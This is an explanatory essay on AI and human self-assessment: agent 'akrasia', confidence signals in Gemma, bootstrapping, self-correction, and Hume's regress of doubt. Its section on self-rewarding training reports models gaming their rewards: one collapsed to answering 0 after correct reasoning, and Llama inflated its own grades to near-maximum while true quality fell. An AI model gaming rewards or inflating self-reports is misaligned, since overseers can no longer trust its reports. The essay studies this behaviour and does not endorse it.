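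The self-assessment does badly on these 101 conclusions because they are the ones it rejects and the agent keeps. It rejects 940 conclusions in all, 880 of them correctly, but the agent has already given up 839 of the 940 for lack of a signal. The veto therefore has an effect only on the remaining 101, which include 57 of the self-assessment's 60 mistaken rejections but only 44 of its 880 correct ones. A designer can't infer from a checker's overall record how often it will be right when it overrules the agent.

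The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the signal were present for 10% of the unsound conclusions instead of 5%, the disputed group would contain 57 sound and 88 unsound conclusions, and the veto would improve the score. The veto would also improve the score with the original signal if the penalty for keeping an unsound conclusion were more than about 1.3 times the reward for keeping a sound one, as it surely would be for a wrong drug dose. Agolli states these assumptions and claims only to have shown that such an agent is possible.

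He doesn't recommend acting on the disputed conclusions unchecked. Suppose reporting a conclusion is scored the same way as keeping it, and checking whether it is sound first deducts 0.2 points. Reporting all 140 kept conclusions unchecked scores 50, and checking them all scores 67. Checking only the 101 that fail the agent's self-assessment scores 73.8. The self-assessment is a good guide to which conclusions to check, though a poor one to which to drop, because 97% of the kept conclusions that pass it are sound, compared with 56% of those that fail. A pharmacist could use such an assistant's doubts the same way, by rechecking the doses it still recommends but can't justify.

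### Training for agreement

A designer might instead reward the agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, and let training determine which one changes. Agolli's second case shows what can go wrong. An auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly judges the conclusion unsupported, but the agent keeps it. The agent that examined the software library also keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, but it should do so, whereas the auditing agent should drop its conclusion.

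Agolli illustrates this with two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions, each containing 100 sound ones. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions, of which 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. A veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 0 in the first group and raises it from −50 to 0 in the second. Teaching the self-assessment to approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls an echo, raises its correct verdicts from 900 to 950 in the first group and lowers them to 850 in the second. Both changes produce perfect agreement, so a training process based only on whether the agent and its self-assessment agree can't distinguish the two groups.

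No experiment that Agolli cites trained a model for exactly this kind of agreement, but some come close. Models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

Agolli proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. If an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to examine the conclusion but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. The examination would have to inspect the disputed step itself, since repeating the method that produced it could repeat the error. Designers should let the self-assessment force withdrawal only if they have evidence that this helps the agent separate sound from unsound reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. They should also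 let reliable information that already guides the agent correct the self-assessment, while keeping the self-assessment's own checks in place. The self-assessment could also delay or qualify an action even when it could not force the agent to withdraw the belief.

That access would end the akrasia in the worked case, because a self-assessment that included the signal would support the disputed conclusions, 57 of which are sound and 44 of which are not. It would also support them if it took into account how often the agent's kept conclusions had proved sound. The example therefore gives level-splitters only limited support. Agolli leaves open whether the agent's akrasia is rational and argues only that forcing the agent to give up its belief would make it worse at its work.

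### Whether models have such a signal

Whether this applies to real systems depends on what makes a model keep or drop an answer. Orgad and colleagues used probes to find signs of error that didn't show up in models' own verdicts, but a model doesn't necessarily use all the information in its activations. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude and measured its confidence from its token probabilities, which separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88. They then told it another model's answer and stated accuracy, and let it answer again. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose both its answer and its accuracy.

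When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma mostly switched if its confidence was below a threshold and mostly kept its answer if its confidence was above it. With the first answer hidden from Gemma, the threshold was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%. The shift around the threshold was abrupt, as one would expect if an internal signal governed whether the model kept its answer.

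The signal was a poor guide to when Gemma should switch. On a question with two options, a good reasoner would ignore advice that is right half the time. If the adviser were 60% or 70% accurate, she would switch only if her confidence in her own answer was below that figure. Gemma gave up many answers that it had good reason to keep, and its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' theorem would justify.

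Gemma also held on to answers, apparently just because they were its own. It switched after contrary advice 39.2% of the time when its first answer was visible and 85.0% of the time when the answer was hidden, even though seeing the answer gave it no new evidence about the city. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, its reluctance to switch disappeared.

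Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence causes such choices. They let Gemma 3 27B either answer a multiple-choice question or abstain, and changed its activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. However, to find this direction, they had defined confidence as the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

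Agolli's case also requires that the self-assessment can't use the signal, and the evidence for this is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models they analysed, even after they controlled for token probabilities. This result and the later finding that stated confidence tracks commitment better than correctness both suggest that models' self-reports share information with whatever makes them keep an answer, which is closer to Agolli's echo than to a self-assessment that can't use the signal. However, Agolli cites an experiment in which models' stated confidence failed to guide their decisions to abstain, even when penalties made abstaining the best choice.

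Agolli concedes a larger gap. All these experiments measured whether answers were correct, but his argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A dose can be right because two arithmetic errors cancelled out, or wrong because someone entered the wrong weight, even though the assistant calculated correctly from it. No study has measured a signal of soundness that a model's self-assessment can't access but that still guides which conclusions the model keeps after a credible warning. The worked case avoids the difference by stipulating that the sound conclusions are true and the unsound ones false.

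To close the gap, Agolli proposes testing agents on investigations already known to be sound or unsound, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false ones from good reasoning. The warnings would also have to vary, with reliable advisers sometimes wrong and assertive ones sometimes unreliable. The crucial measurement is how much more often the signal accompanies sound reasoning than unsound reasoning among conclusions that fail the self-assessment. In the worked case, it does so 19 times as often, and a ratio below about 15 would favour the veto.

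### Two outputs or two attitudes

A language model may assert that a function is unsafe and then, in reply to another prompt, write that its analysis doesn't justify that claim. Agolli accepts that these two outputs alone wouldn't make the model akratic. A person who contradicts herself normally has a belief and a judgement about that belief, but the model may simply have responded to two different prompts. A model also isn't akratic if it abandons its answer when a user objects, because it no longer holds the belief.

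Agolli looks instead at how each state affects the agent's later work. The conclusion counts as a belief only if the agent reasons from it and acts on it without the reservations it would attach to a working hypothesis. The self-assessment counts as a judgement about that belief only if it affects how the agent qualifies its report, whether it asks for verification, and how it answers when asked whether the conclusion is established. A dosing assistant might meet both conditions if it used a dose to plan the rest of a patient's treatment while asking the pharmacist to check that dose.

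He also describes an experiment in which researchers would change the internal signal while leaving the warning alone, and see whether the agent's decision to keep its conclusion changed while its self-assessment stayed the same. They would then vary the evaluator's record while leaving the signal alone. When the signal is strong, this should change the agent's self-assessment but not what it keeps. If both results held, the two states would have separate grounds, and it would be hard to dismiss them as one attitude expressed inconsistently.

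Agolli's argument about design doesn't depend on whether the model's two outputs are a belief and a judgement. If they aren't, the philosophical dispute about akrasia doesn't apply to the model, but a hospital would still have to decide what to do when the assistant gives a dose and a second output rejects the calculation behind it. The second output's general record wouldn't show how often it is right in those cases.

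## Confirming one's own reliability with one's own outputs

If the hospital has kept no record of the assistant's doses, the assistant could try to compile one by going back over its last 1,000 calculations and deciding which were right. It could then take the result as its expected reliability. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone concludes from a source's own outputs that the source is reliable. Most of them reject this kind of argument, but they disagree about what is wrong with it, and so about which self-checks are worth anything.

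### The driver and the fuel gauge

The standard example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel (2000). Roxanne has never looked into whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. The reading matches her belief about the tank, so she concludes that the gauge was right that time. She does this every day for weeks, and although the readings vary, she concludes that each one is correct. Eventually she infers that the gauge is reliable, even though she has never checked the tank any other way.

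Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge happens to be reliable, so a reliabilist has to count Roxanne's belief about the tank as justified each day, and her belief that the gauge is reliable follows by ordinary deduction and induction. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that rejecting the induction doesn't solve the problem. In its variant, Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can deduce from a single reading that it is always right.

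A theory could block this by requiring Roxanne to have reason to trust the gauge before she relies on it. Cohen (2010) considers the same requirement for perception in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. If people can't trust their senses without first having reason to think them reliable, and can't get that reason without using their senses, they can never trust them. Dropping the requirement leads to what Cohen calls the problem of easy knowledge. Suppose a table looks red to someone, so she believes that it is red. A red table isn't a white table under red light, so she seems able to rule out trick lighting just by looking.

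In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) replaces the gauge with the thinker's own judgement. He discusses two friends who assess the same evidence and regard each other as equally good at it. According to the extra weight view, when they disagree, one friend may still think she is more likely to be right. Suppose she puts that chance at 60%, and that one of the two is right each time. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right about 60 times and her friend about 40. She now seems to have evidence that she is the better judge, although nobody has checked any of the answers and her friend could reach the opposite conclusion in the same way. Elga considers this absurd and argues that she should give her friend's conclusions the same weight as her own.

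The equal weight view can lead to bootstrapping too. In *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping*, Tal examines a simple version of the view, which says the rational response to a disagreement is always to settle on a confidence between the two. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident in a dose and another model is 85% confident in it, both because of the same arithmetic slip. They could both move to 90% just by comparing figures, and the simple rule would count that confidence as rational. One defence is to apply the rule only to parties whose confidence was rational before they disagreed.

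### Explanations of the fault

Titelbaum objects that Roxanne's procedure could not have counted against her conclusion. He relies on an old idea in epistemology, that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if, before it begins, the thinker has no justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't give her justification for rejecting it, and knows that the investigation will justify the claim if the claim is true. Roxanne is in this position if she accepts reliabilism and can predict her own reasoning.

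In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it isn't. The King will hear much the same stories either way, so they can't justify believing the rumour, even if every story is true. Somebody who drills for oil directly above an oilfield is also bound to find it, but she doesn't know that beforehand, so her investigation is fair.

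Titelbaum proves that no-lose investigations would be impossible if thinkers could always tell when they lacked justification. If Roxanne finished her readings and noticed that she still had no justification for trusting the gauge, she could infer that the gauge was unreliable, because a reliable one would have given her justification. But then the investigation could have come out against the gauge, which breaks the second condition. The only alternative is that she was certain to end up with justification, but then she could have known this in advance and would have been justified before she started, which breaks the first condition. A language model that has learned a wrong dosing rule as firmly as a right one may be unable to notice that it lacks justification, so it can't rely on this proof to rule out no-lose investigations.

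The no-lose test is too lenient on its own because it permits any check that could have come out badly. Suppose one rare fault would make Roxanne's gauge show an impossible level, such as 130% full. Her readings could then reveal that the gauge was broken, so her investigation would no longer be no-lose. But a month of readings between 0% and 100% would be evidence only against that one fault. How much a good result supports the gauge depends on how likely a bad result would have been if the gauge were faulty.

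Jonathan Weisberg holds that an intermediate conclusion can't give a further conclusion more support than the original evidence gives it. Roxanne's original evidence is a list of gauge readings, which doesn't by itself make it probable that the gauge is reliable, since a broken gauge could have produced the same list. She concludes that it is reliable only by turning the readings into beliefs about the tank and using those beliefs as new premises. Weisberg's principle rules out this argument whatever she knows in advance. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that rejecting all reasoning of this type goes too far, and that modest restrictions are enough to block her argument. Scientists often use part of a theory to calculate a quantity from their data and then use that quantity to test the theory, which can be a fair test if different data would have refuted it.

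Christensen's Independence principle offers another explanation. Under this principle, a thinker may not use her reasoning to answer a challenge to that same reasoning. When the assistant and the pharmacist disagree about a dose, the assistant may not use its own calculation as grounds for concluding that the pharmacist is mistaken. The principle has to be extended to cover Roxanne, since nobody has challenged her gauge. It allows a check by a different method, but it can be hard to say when a method is different. If the assistant recalculates a dose from the same remembered rule, it checks its arithmetic but not the rule.

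### Five approvals

The difference between a fresh check and a repeated one can be large. Suppose the assistant's doses are right 70% of the time, and that its self-check approves 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. If the checks are independent, each approval multiplies the odds that the dose is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19:

odds after n approvals = (0.70/0.30) × (0.95/0.80)ⁿ

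One approval raises the chance that the dose is right from 70% to 73%, as in the earlier table, and five independent approvals raise it to 85%. Checks are independent here if a second check is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as it is to catch any other error. If the later checks only repeat the first, they will approve whatever it approved, so the chance stays at 73%.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the wrong doses come from arithmetic slips and half from wrongly learned rules. The check can't distinguish a dose based on a wrong rule from a correct dose, so it approves 95% of both. It approves 65% of the slips, so it approves 80% of wrong doses overall. Each new check has a fresh chance of catching a slip.

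| Approvals in a row | Independent checks | Half the errors from wrong rules | Later checks repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 73% |

The middle column never rises above 82%, because repeated checks can remove the slips but not the errors in the rules. A pharmacist who sees five approvals can't tell which column applies until someone runs the repeated checks on doses already known to be right or wrong. Roxanne's method is the extreme case. She approves every reading, right or wrong, so her approval doesn't change the odds.

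### Models that judge their own answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

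Earlier studies had found that self-review helped, but they had used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on everyday knowledge questions rose to 89.7%. A procedure that changes only wrong answers can't lower accuracy, even if it picks the new answers at random, so at least some of the gain came from the key.

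These reviews don't closely resemble Roxanne's readings, because they often judged the model's answers to be wrong. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its mathematics answers, and it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. The reviews would pass the no-lose test, but they separated right answers from wrong ones too poorly for the models to rely on them.

A review that lowers accuracy may still be useful. GPT-4 started with 95.5% of its answers right, so a review that corrected every error but made one in twenty right answers wrong would have lowered its accuracy slightly. The GPT-4 tests also used only 200 questions, so the fall from 95.5% to 89.0% was a net loss of 13 right answers. The results are a good reason not to let a model overwrite its answers automatically, but a review might help someone choose which answers to check.

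A study of models as judges more closely resembles Elga's example of the two friends. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, without labels showing which model wrote which. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The questions covered mathematics, facts and programming, and all had verifiable answers.

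Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 86% of mathematics cases and 73% of factual cases where that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. If it used these verdicts to estimate its own reliability, it would count most of those wrong answers as correct. Yet it was an excellent judge by another measure. When exactly one of the two mathematics answers was right and Qwen chose its own, that choice was correct 96.57% of the time.

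Both figures can hold because Qwen was usually the one with the right answer. Its verdicts added little evidence of that. Qwen preferred its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong and in at most 100% of the cases where it was right, so the preference multiplies the odds that Qwen is right by at most 1.16. The self-check in the dose example provides slightly stronger evidence.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early studies confused self-preference with quality, because a model much better than its rival may be right to prefer its own answers every time. Chen and colleagues address that problem by using verified answers, but these don't show whether the judge favoured a wrong answer because it was its own or would have favoured the same mistake from any model. The same misunderstanding could lead a model to give a wrong answer and then to favour it.

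Reasoning before the verdict made the models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The effect was strongest in models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so the results from 2023 are a poor guide to what reasoning models can do. The improvement was proportionally larger in mathematics and programming than in factual questions. A likely reason is that checking a solution can be easier than finding it, whereas checking a fact from memory means recalling it again, which is no easier the second time. For example, substituting a proposed solution into an equation takes less work than solving the equation and uses different steps, so a mistake in the solution needn't reappear in the check.

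### Rewards from the model itself

Developers can also use a model's verdicts to train it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, answer each training problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct, giving matching answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. At its best, the model got about twice as many problems right as before on competition tests it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model rewarded according to the real answers.

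Agreement among answers can be evidence that they are right, because mistakes in a calculation tend to produce different wrong answers. This differs from bootstrapping of Roxanne's kind, which should have taught the model nothing. In a separate test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of school mathematics problems right with one answer and 88.2% when its most common answer out of nine was used.

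On the third training set, which was large and difficult, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximized the reward, which was based on agreement among the model's own answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

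*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel after finding the right result, and it received full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same pattern of answering 0 after correct reasoning, and reports that two other forms of self-reward also collapsed.

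Roxanne's gauge stays the same however often she trusts it. In this kind of training, each round changes the model that casts the next vote, so rewarding agreement can destroy the link between agreement and truth that made the votes useful. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the model as it was before this training, the process became much more stable and worked about as well. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, even when they identified those problems by how often the model's answers agreed. Their simplest remedy used outside evidence. They set aside 1% of the problems, about 170, with known answers and stopped training when accuracy on those peaked.

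The votes may explain only part of the early improvement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that models can also improve from spurious rewards or from test questions that leaked into their training data, and it says it is still unsettled when training without an answer key works.

A majority vote at least requires many answers to agree, whereas a model that sets its own reward needs no such agreement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested this second arrangement. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each completed a task and then graded the result from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure. In a control condition, they gave no grades.

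When Llama's grades determined its reward for one-sentence news summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95. By the outside measure, the summaries scored about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. Llama could always give a grade of 1, and honest grades would have averaged less, so inflating the grades earned more reward. The King can likewise order favourable stories whatever the truth about the jester. But he might come to believe the rumour, whereas training may only have taught the model to write a high number. The experiment measured only the written grades, so it can't show whether any internal estimate of quality rose with them.

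The models overrated their summaries even when the grades had no effect on the reward. Their grades exceeded the outside scores by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. The outside measure, ROUGE, compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores low. The difference between the two reward conditions is stronger evidence, since both used ROUGE. On single-digit arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clear, grades that didn't affect the reward were about right or too low. Making the grade the reward inflated grades on those tasks too, though Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

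### Scoring against the facts

Roxanne could test her gauge by lowering a dipstick into the tank. She would need her eyes to read both, but she isn't testing her eyes, and a faulty gauge wouldn't make her misread the dipstick, so she would see any mismatch. For the same reason, the hospital can build a track record by scoring the assistant's own outputs against the facts without bootstrapping.

In the dose example, the assistant's measured accuracy depends on who scores it. If 700 of its 1,000 doses are right, a hospital that compares them with the correct doses will count 700. If the assistant scores them with its own check, it will approve 665 right doses and 240 wrong ones, for a self-scored accuracy of 90.5%. If only 400 doses were right, the hospital would count 400, but the assistant would still approve 860. Its accuracy would fall by 30 points, but its self-scored accuracy would fall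 by only 4.5. Someone who knew how often the check approves right and wrong doses could work back from 905 approvals to about 700 right doses, but learning those two rates requires comparing the check's verdicts with the correct doses.

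## When the doubt applies to itself

If a hospital scores the assistant's self-check against the correct doses, somebody has to decide which doses are correct. That person can make mistakes, and so can anyone who reviews the decision. The philosopher David Hume thought that a series of doubts like this, followed to its end, would destroy every belief.

### Hume's shrinking probability

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume begins with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people misapply them, so a sum deserves only as much confidence as the record of the person who did it. Hume notes that merchants don't rely on a bookkeeper's skill alone, but also structure their accounts to guard against mistakes. A reasoner who estimates her own reliability makes a second judgement, which may also be wrong, so she needs a third judgement about the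 second, and so on without end. Hume claims that every step, even a favourable one, lowers the original probability, "till at last there remain nothing" of it.

Hume didn't give up his beliefs, and he thought nobody could. He says that after the first step or two of doubt, the effort becomes unnatural and the ideas faint, so further doubts lose their effect. He concluded that belief depends more on custom and feeling than on reasoning. His answer relies on human psychology, so it wouldn't obviously help a system that could keep doubting without strain. Whether the argument is valid matters more for such a system.

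Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, argue that it isn't. They imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and correctly gets 500,500. He gives his answer a probability of at least 75%, gives that estimate a probability of at least 75%, and so on. Readers of Hume from Charles Peirce to W. V. Quine assumed that Maurice should multiply these figures. If each is exactly 75%, his confidence falls to 56%, then 42%, and is below 1% by the seventeenth figure.

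Multiplying leaves out the chance that Maurice is right even though his judgement was unsound. Suppose a belief is 90% likely to be true when one's judgement is sound and 50% likely when it isn't, and one's judgement is 80% likely to be sound. The product of 90% and 80% is 72%, but that is only the probability that the judgement is sound and the belief is true. The belief may also be true by luck, so the full probability is

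P(true) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82

The 80% is open to doubt as well. Suppose the same two figures apply at every level, so that each judgement is 90% likely to be sound if the judgement about it is sound, and 50% likely if not. If p is the probability at one level and p′ the probability at the next level up, then

p = 0.9 × p′ + 0.5 × (1 − p′) = 0.5 + 0.4 × p′

In an endless series, p settles at 0.5/0.6, or 83%, where both levels have the same value, regardless of the starting point. Someone certain that the last judgement in the series is sound gets 90% with one level of doubt, 86% with two and 84.4% with three, while someone certain that it is unsound gets 50%, 70% and 78%.

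Atkinson and Peijnenburg say that something does shrink to nothing in the corrected argument, in this example the effect of the remote doubts, though this is probably not what Hume had in mind. Each extra level reduces the effect of the last judgement to 40% of what it was, so after ten levels that judgement can change the probability of the belief by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

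People can underestimate their own reliability, which Hume also overlooked when he assumed that doubt about an estimate can only lower it. Uncertainty about an estimate lowers confidence only when overestimates are likelier or larger than underestimates.

Repeated doubt does reduce confidence to zero if the second figure is zero at every level, so that an unsound judgement is never right by luck, and the first figure stays at, say, 90%. But if the losses shrink fast enough, some confidence remains even when the second figure is always zero. Losses of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on would leave about 89% of the original, so Hume was wrong that nothing finite can survive an endless series of reductions.

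It is also odd for a sceptic to end up at zero. Someone who gives zero probability to the claim that a plane has enough fuel is certain that it doesn't, and the same argument would reduce the probability of that second claim to zero as well. It makes more sense for doubt to return a reasoner to the confidence she would have had without her reasoning. This happens if any error higher in the series would certainly make the original reasoning unsound, because the probability that the original reasoning is sound then falls to zero. Her remaining confidence might be 50% for the claim about fuel, but much lower for a claim about a dose.

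Some philosophers reject this whole treatment. David Owen denies that Hume was concerned with formal probabilities. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) argues that a more fundamental objection is that reason never obliges anyone to repeat the doubt. The hospital's record makes this plausible. If 300 of 1,000 doses were wrong, that count already includes errors from bad arithmetic, misremembered rules and misplaced confidence, so there is no reason to deduct more for each. The hospital should still allow for a small sample or mistakes in scoring, but it can estimate how large those problems are.

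### Doubts that never settle

The corrected series settles because each further doubt matters less than the one before. A reasoner cannot settle, however, if she knows that a claim is true exactly when her confidence in it is below 50%. If she is 80% confident, the claim is false, so she should drop to zero. But at zero the claim is true, so she should be certain of it. In general, any confidence below 50% requires her to move to 100%, and any confidence of 50% or more requires her to move to zero.

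A user could put a language model in a similar position by asking how confident it is that the percentage it is about to write will be below 50. Writing 20 would make the claim true, and writing 80 would make it false. Even if the model could predict its answer, it could not state an accurate confidence. The best available answer is 50, which has a Brier score of 0.25, while 0 and 100 both score 1, the worst possible.

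Philosophers call someone in this position an anti-expert about the claim. In a well-known example from Earl Conee, a neurologist has studied a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when they aren't. She has seen it work on many others, and then someone switches it on while she is wearing it.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which don't track the truth well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to get things wrong. They argue that evidence of each calls for a very different response, and they prove limits on how far people can reasonably consider themselves mistaken. The simplest case follows from the earlier point that a coherent thinker who knows she is 95% confident in an answer can give it only a 5% chance of being wrong. On a yes-or-no question, she always favours the answer she thinks likelier,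 so she can never think that answer more than 50% likely to be wrong. She therefore can't expect to be wrong on more than half of any set of such questions, though she can believe that somebody else was, or that she herself was last year.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egan and Elga conclude that people should never believe they are currently anti-experts. They think someone with evidence that she is one should conclude that she has been one, and change the belief in question. The encyclopedia's entry objects that a fault in her earlier self gives her no reason to revise her current view, and that she would be incoherent if she admitted the fault in her current self.

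The same objection applies to milder cases. Egan and Elga describe a man with a failing memory who thinks a student's name is Sarah and then overhears someone call her Kate. They calculate that he will lose more confidence if he has already allowed for his memory by starting at 90% instead of 99%. But they assume the drop from 99% to 90%, which is the step that needs explaining.

The objection is easier to resolve for a language model that writes an answer and then reviews it. Because the answer is already written, the model can conclude that it is probably wrong without concluding that the review is wrong too. The model still needs some reason to think that the fault in the answer hasn't affected the review.

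Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that it can be rational to call oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases where doing so makes real people more rational. This is compatible with Egan and Elga's limits, because ordinary people are neither fully coherent nor fully aware of their own beliefs.

Conee advises the neurologist to suspend judgement on the claim about her brain. She would then know that she doesn't believe it, and the device's record would imply that it is true, but Conee allows her not to draw that conclusion. Roy Sorensen thinks this sets the standard of rationality too low. He thinks she should refuse to accept that the device works on her, however good its record.

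In *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Raleigh argues that this refusal isn't always possible. He considers a person deciding whether to believe that she is not in her current total mental state, which would include the new belief. If she believes it, she is wrong, and she can work out that her position is unstable without any evidence about a device. Likewise, a model asked about the percentage it is about to write can't solve its problem by doubting a laboratory's data, because the problem comes from the meaning of the question.

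### Rules that turn against themselves

General rules for handling doubt can cause similar trouble. Under a conciliatory rule, a thinker who disagrees with someone equally well informed and capable should move towards that person's opinion. Suppose the dosing assistant follows this rule, and the pharmacist gives a different dose and adds that nobody should change an answer just because someone disagrees. If the assistant gives weight to her opinion about the dose, it seems it should also give weight to her opinion about the rule.

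Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, gives the example of Connie, who is 99% confident in the conciliatory rule. Steadman, whose judgement she respects as much as her own, is equally confident in a steadfast rule, under which people keep their opinions when others disagree. Connie yields and drops to 50%, but now she thinks there is an even chance that yielding was a mistake. If she averages the 50% her own rule requires with the 99% Steadman's rule would let her keep, she gets about 75%. At 75% she again thinks yielding was probably right, so she moves down to about 62%, and the adjustments continue.

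Matt Weiner found that these adjustments can settle. If Connie and Steadman both start out certain, her final confidence c has to satisfy

c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 1

which gives two-thirds. As in the corrected version of Hume's series, this is the figure that a further adjustment would leave unchanged. Christensen doubts that it is a reasonable place to stop. The more likely Connie thinks the conciliatory rule is to be correct, the more weight she gives to its requirement that she be less confident of it. In effect, she counts the rule's being true as a reason to doubt it.

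Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, raises the different problem that the conciliatory rule makes inconsistent demands. In his example, method M requires one belief after lightning followed by a rainbow. But M also requires switching to method N as soon as lightning appears, and N requires an incompatible belief after the same sequence, so nobody can do everything M requires. The conciliatory rule seems to have the same fault when capable people reject it. It requires the assistant to compromise about the dose, but it also lowers the assistant's confidence in compromise, and so seems to require less compromise.

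Elga considers this a refutation. He proposes that people should revise their views on many matters when others disagree, but not their view of how to respond to disagreement. He says they should even be certain that this revised rule is correct. He argues that the exemption isn't arbitrary, because every fundamental rule for forming beliefs needs one, since a rule that ever required its own rejection would be inconsistent.

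Blessenohl (2015) argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that this defends only half of the proposal. The usual reason for yielding to an equal who disagrees is that the disagreement is evidence of a mistake in one's own reasoning. That reason applies equally to reasoning about disagreement, so Elga's followers can't rely on it elsewhere and reject what it implies about their own rule.

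John Pittard tries to derive the exemption from respect for other people's judgement. Suppose Alice holds the conciliatory rule and Bob rejects it. If she becomes less confident in the rule because he disagrees, she gives weight to his opinion but relies on the rule he rejects. If she stays as confident as before, she gives no weight to his opinion but avoids reasoning that he disputes. Pittard sees no reason to think either choice respects Bob more, so Alice has no reason to become less confident in the rule.

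Blessenohl answers that the usual argument for yielding is about evidence and doesn't support treating these two kinds of respect as equally important. Pittard's argument also covers only people who reject the rule outright. If Bob merely has some doubts about it, Alice should become somewhat less confident, and the inconsistency returns.

Christensen also objects to the exemption because the reasoning that leads someone to Elga's view is as fallible as the rest of her philosophical reasoning. To stay certain of the view when more talented philosophers disagree, she would have to think she was either unusually safe from error on this one topic or very lucky.

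Christensen's own reply begins with how much Elga's argument would rule out. Someone who has thought about a complicated question for ten minutes should surely lose some confidence on learning that many people, most of them smarter, have thought about it for a long time and independently reached the opposite answer. But a rule requiring this would also apply to opinions about the rule itself, so Elga's argument would refute it too. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, similarly finds that many views about disagreement risk undermining themselves.

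Christensen then argues that the conciliatory rule doesn't contradict itself. Connie could lose confidence in the rule and still make every compromise it requires. This looks wrong only because people also ought to hold the beliefs they consider rational. Christensen accepts both ideals and concludes that they sometimes conflict, so even the best response falls short of one of them. Bryan Frances had suggested following the rule without believing it, on the grounds that it is at least close to the truth. Christensen objects that the rule's opponents also dispute that it is close to the truth.

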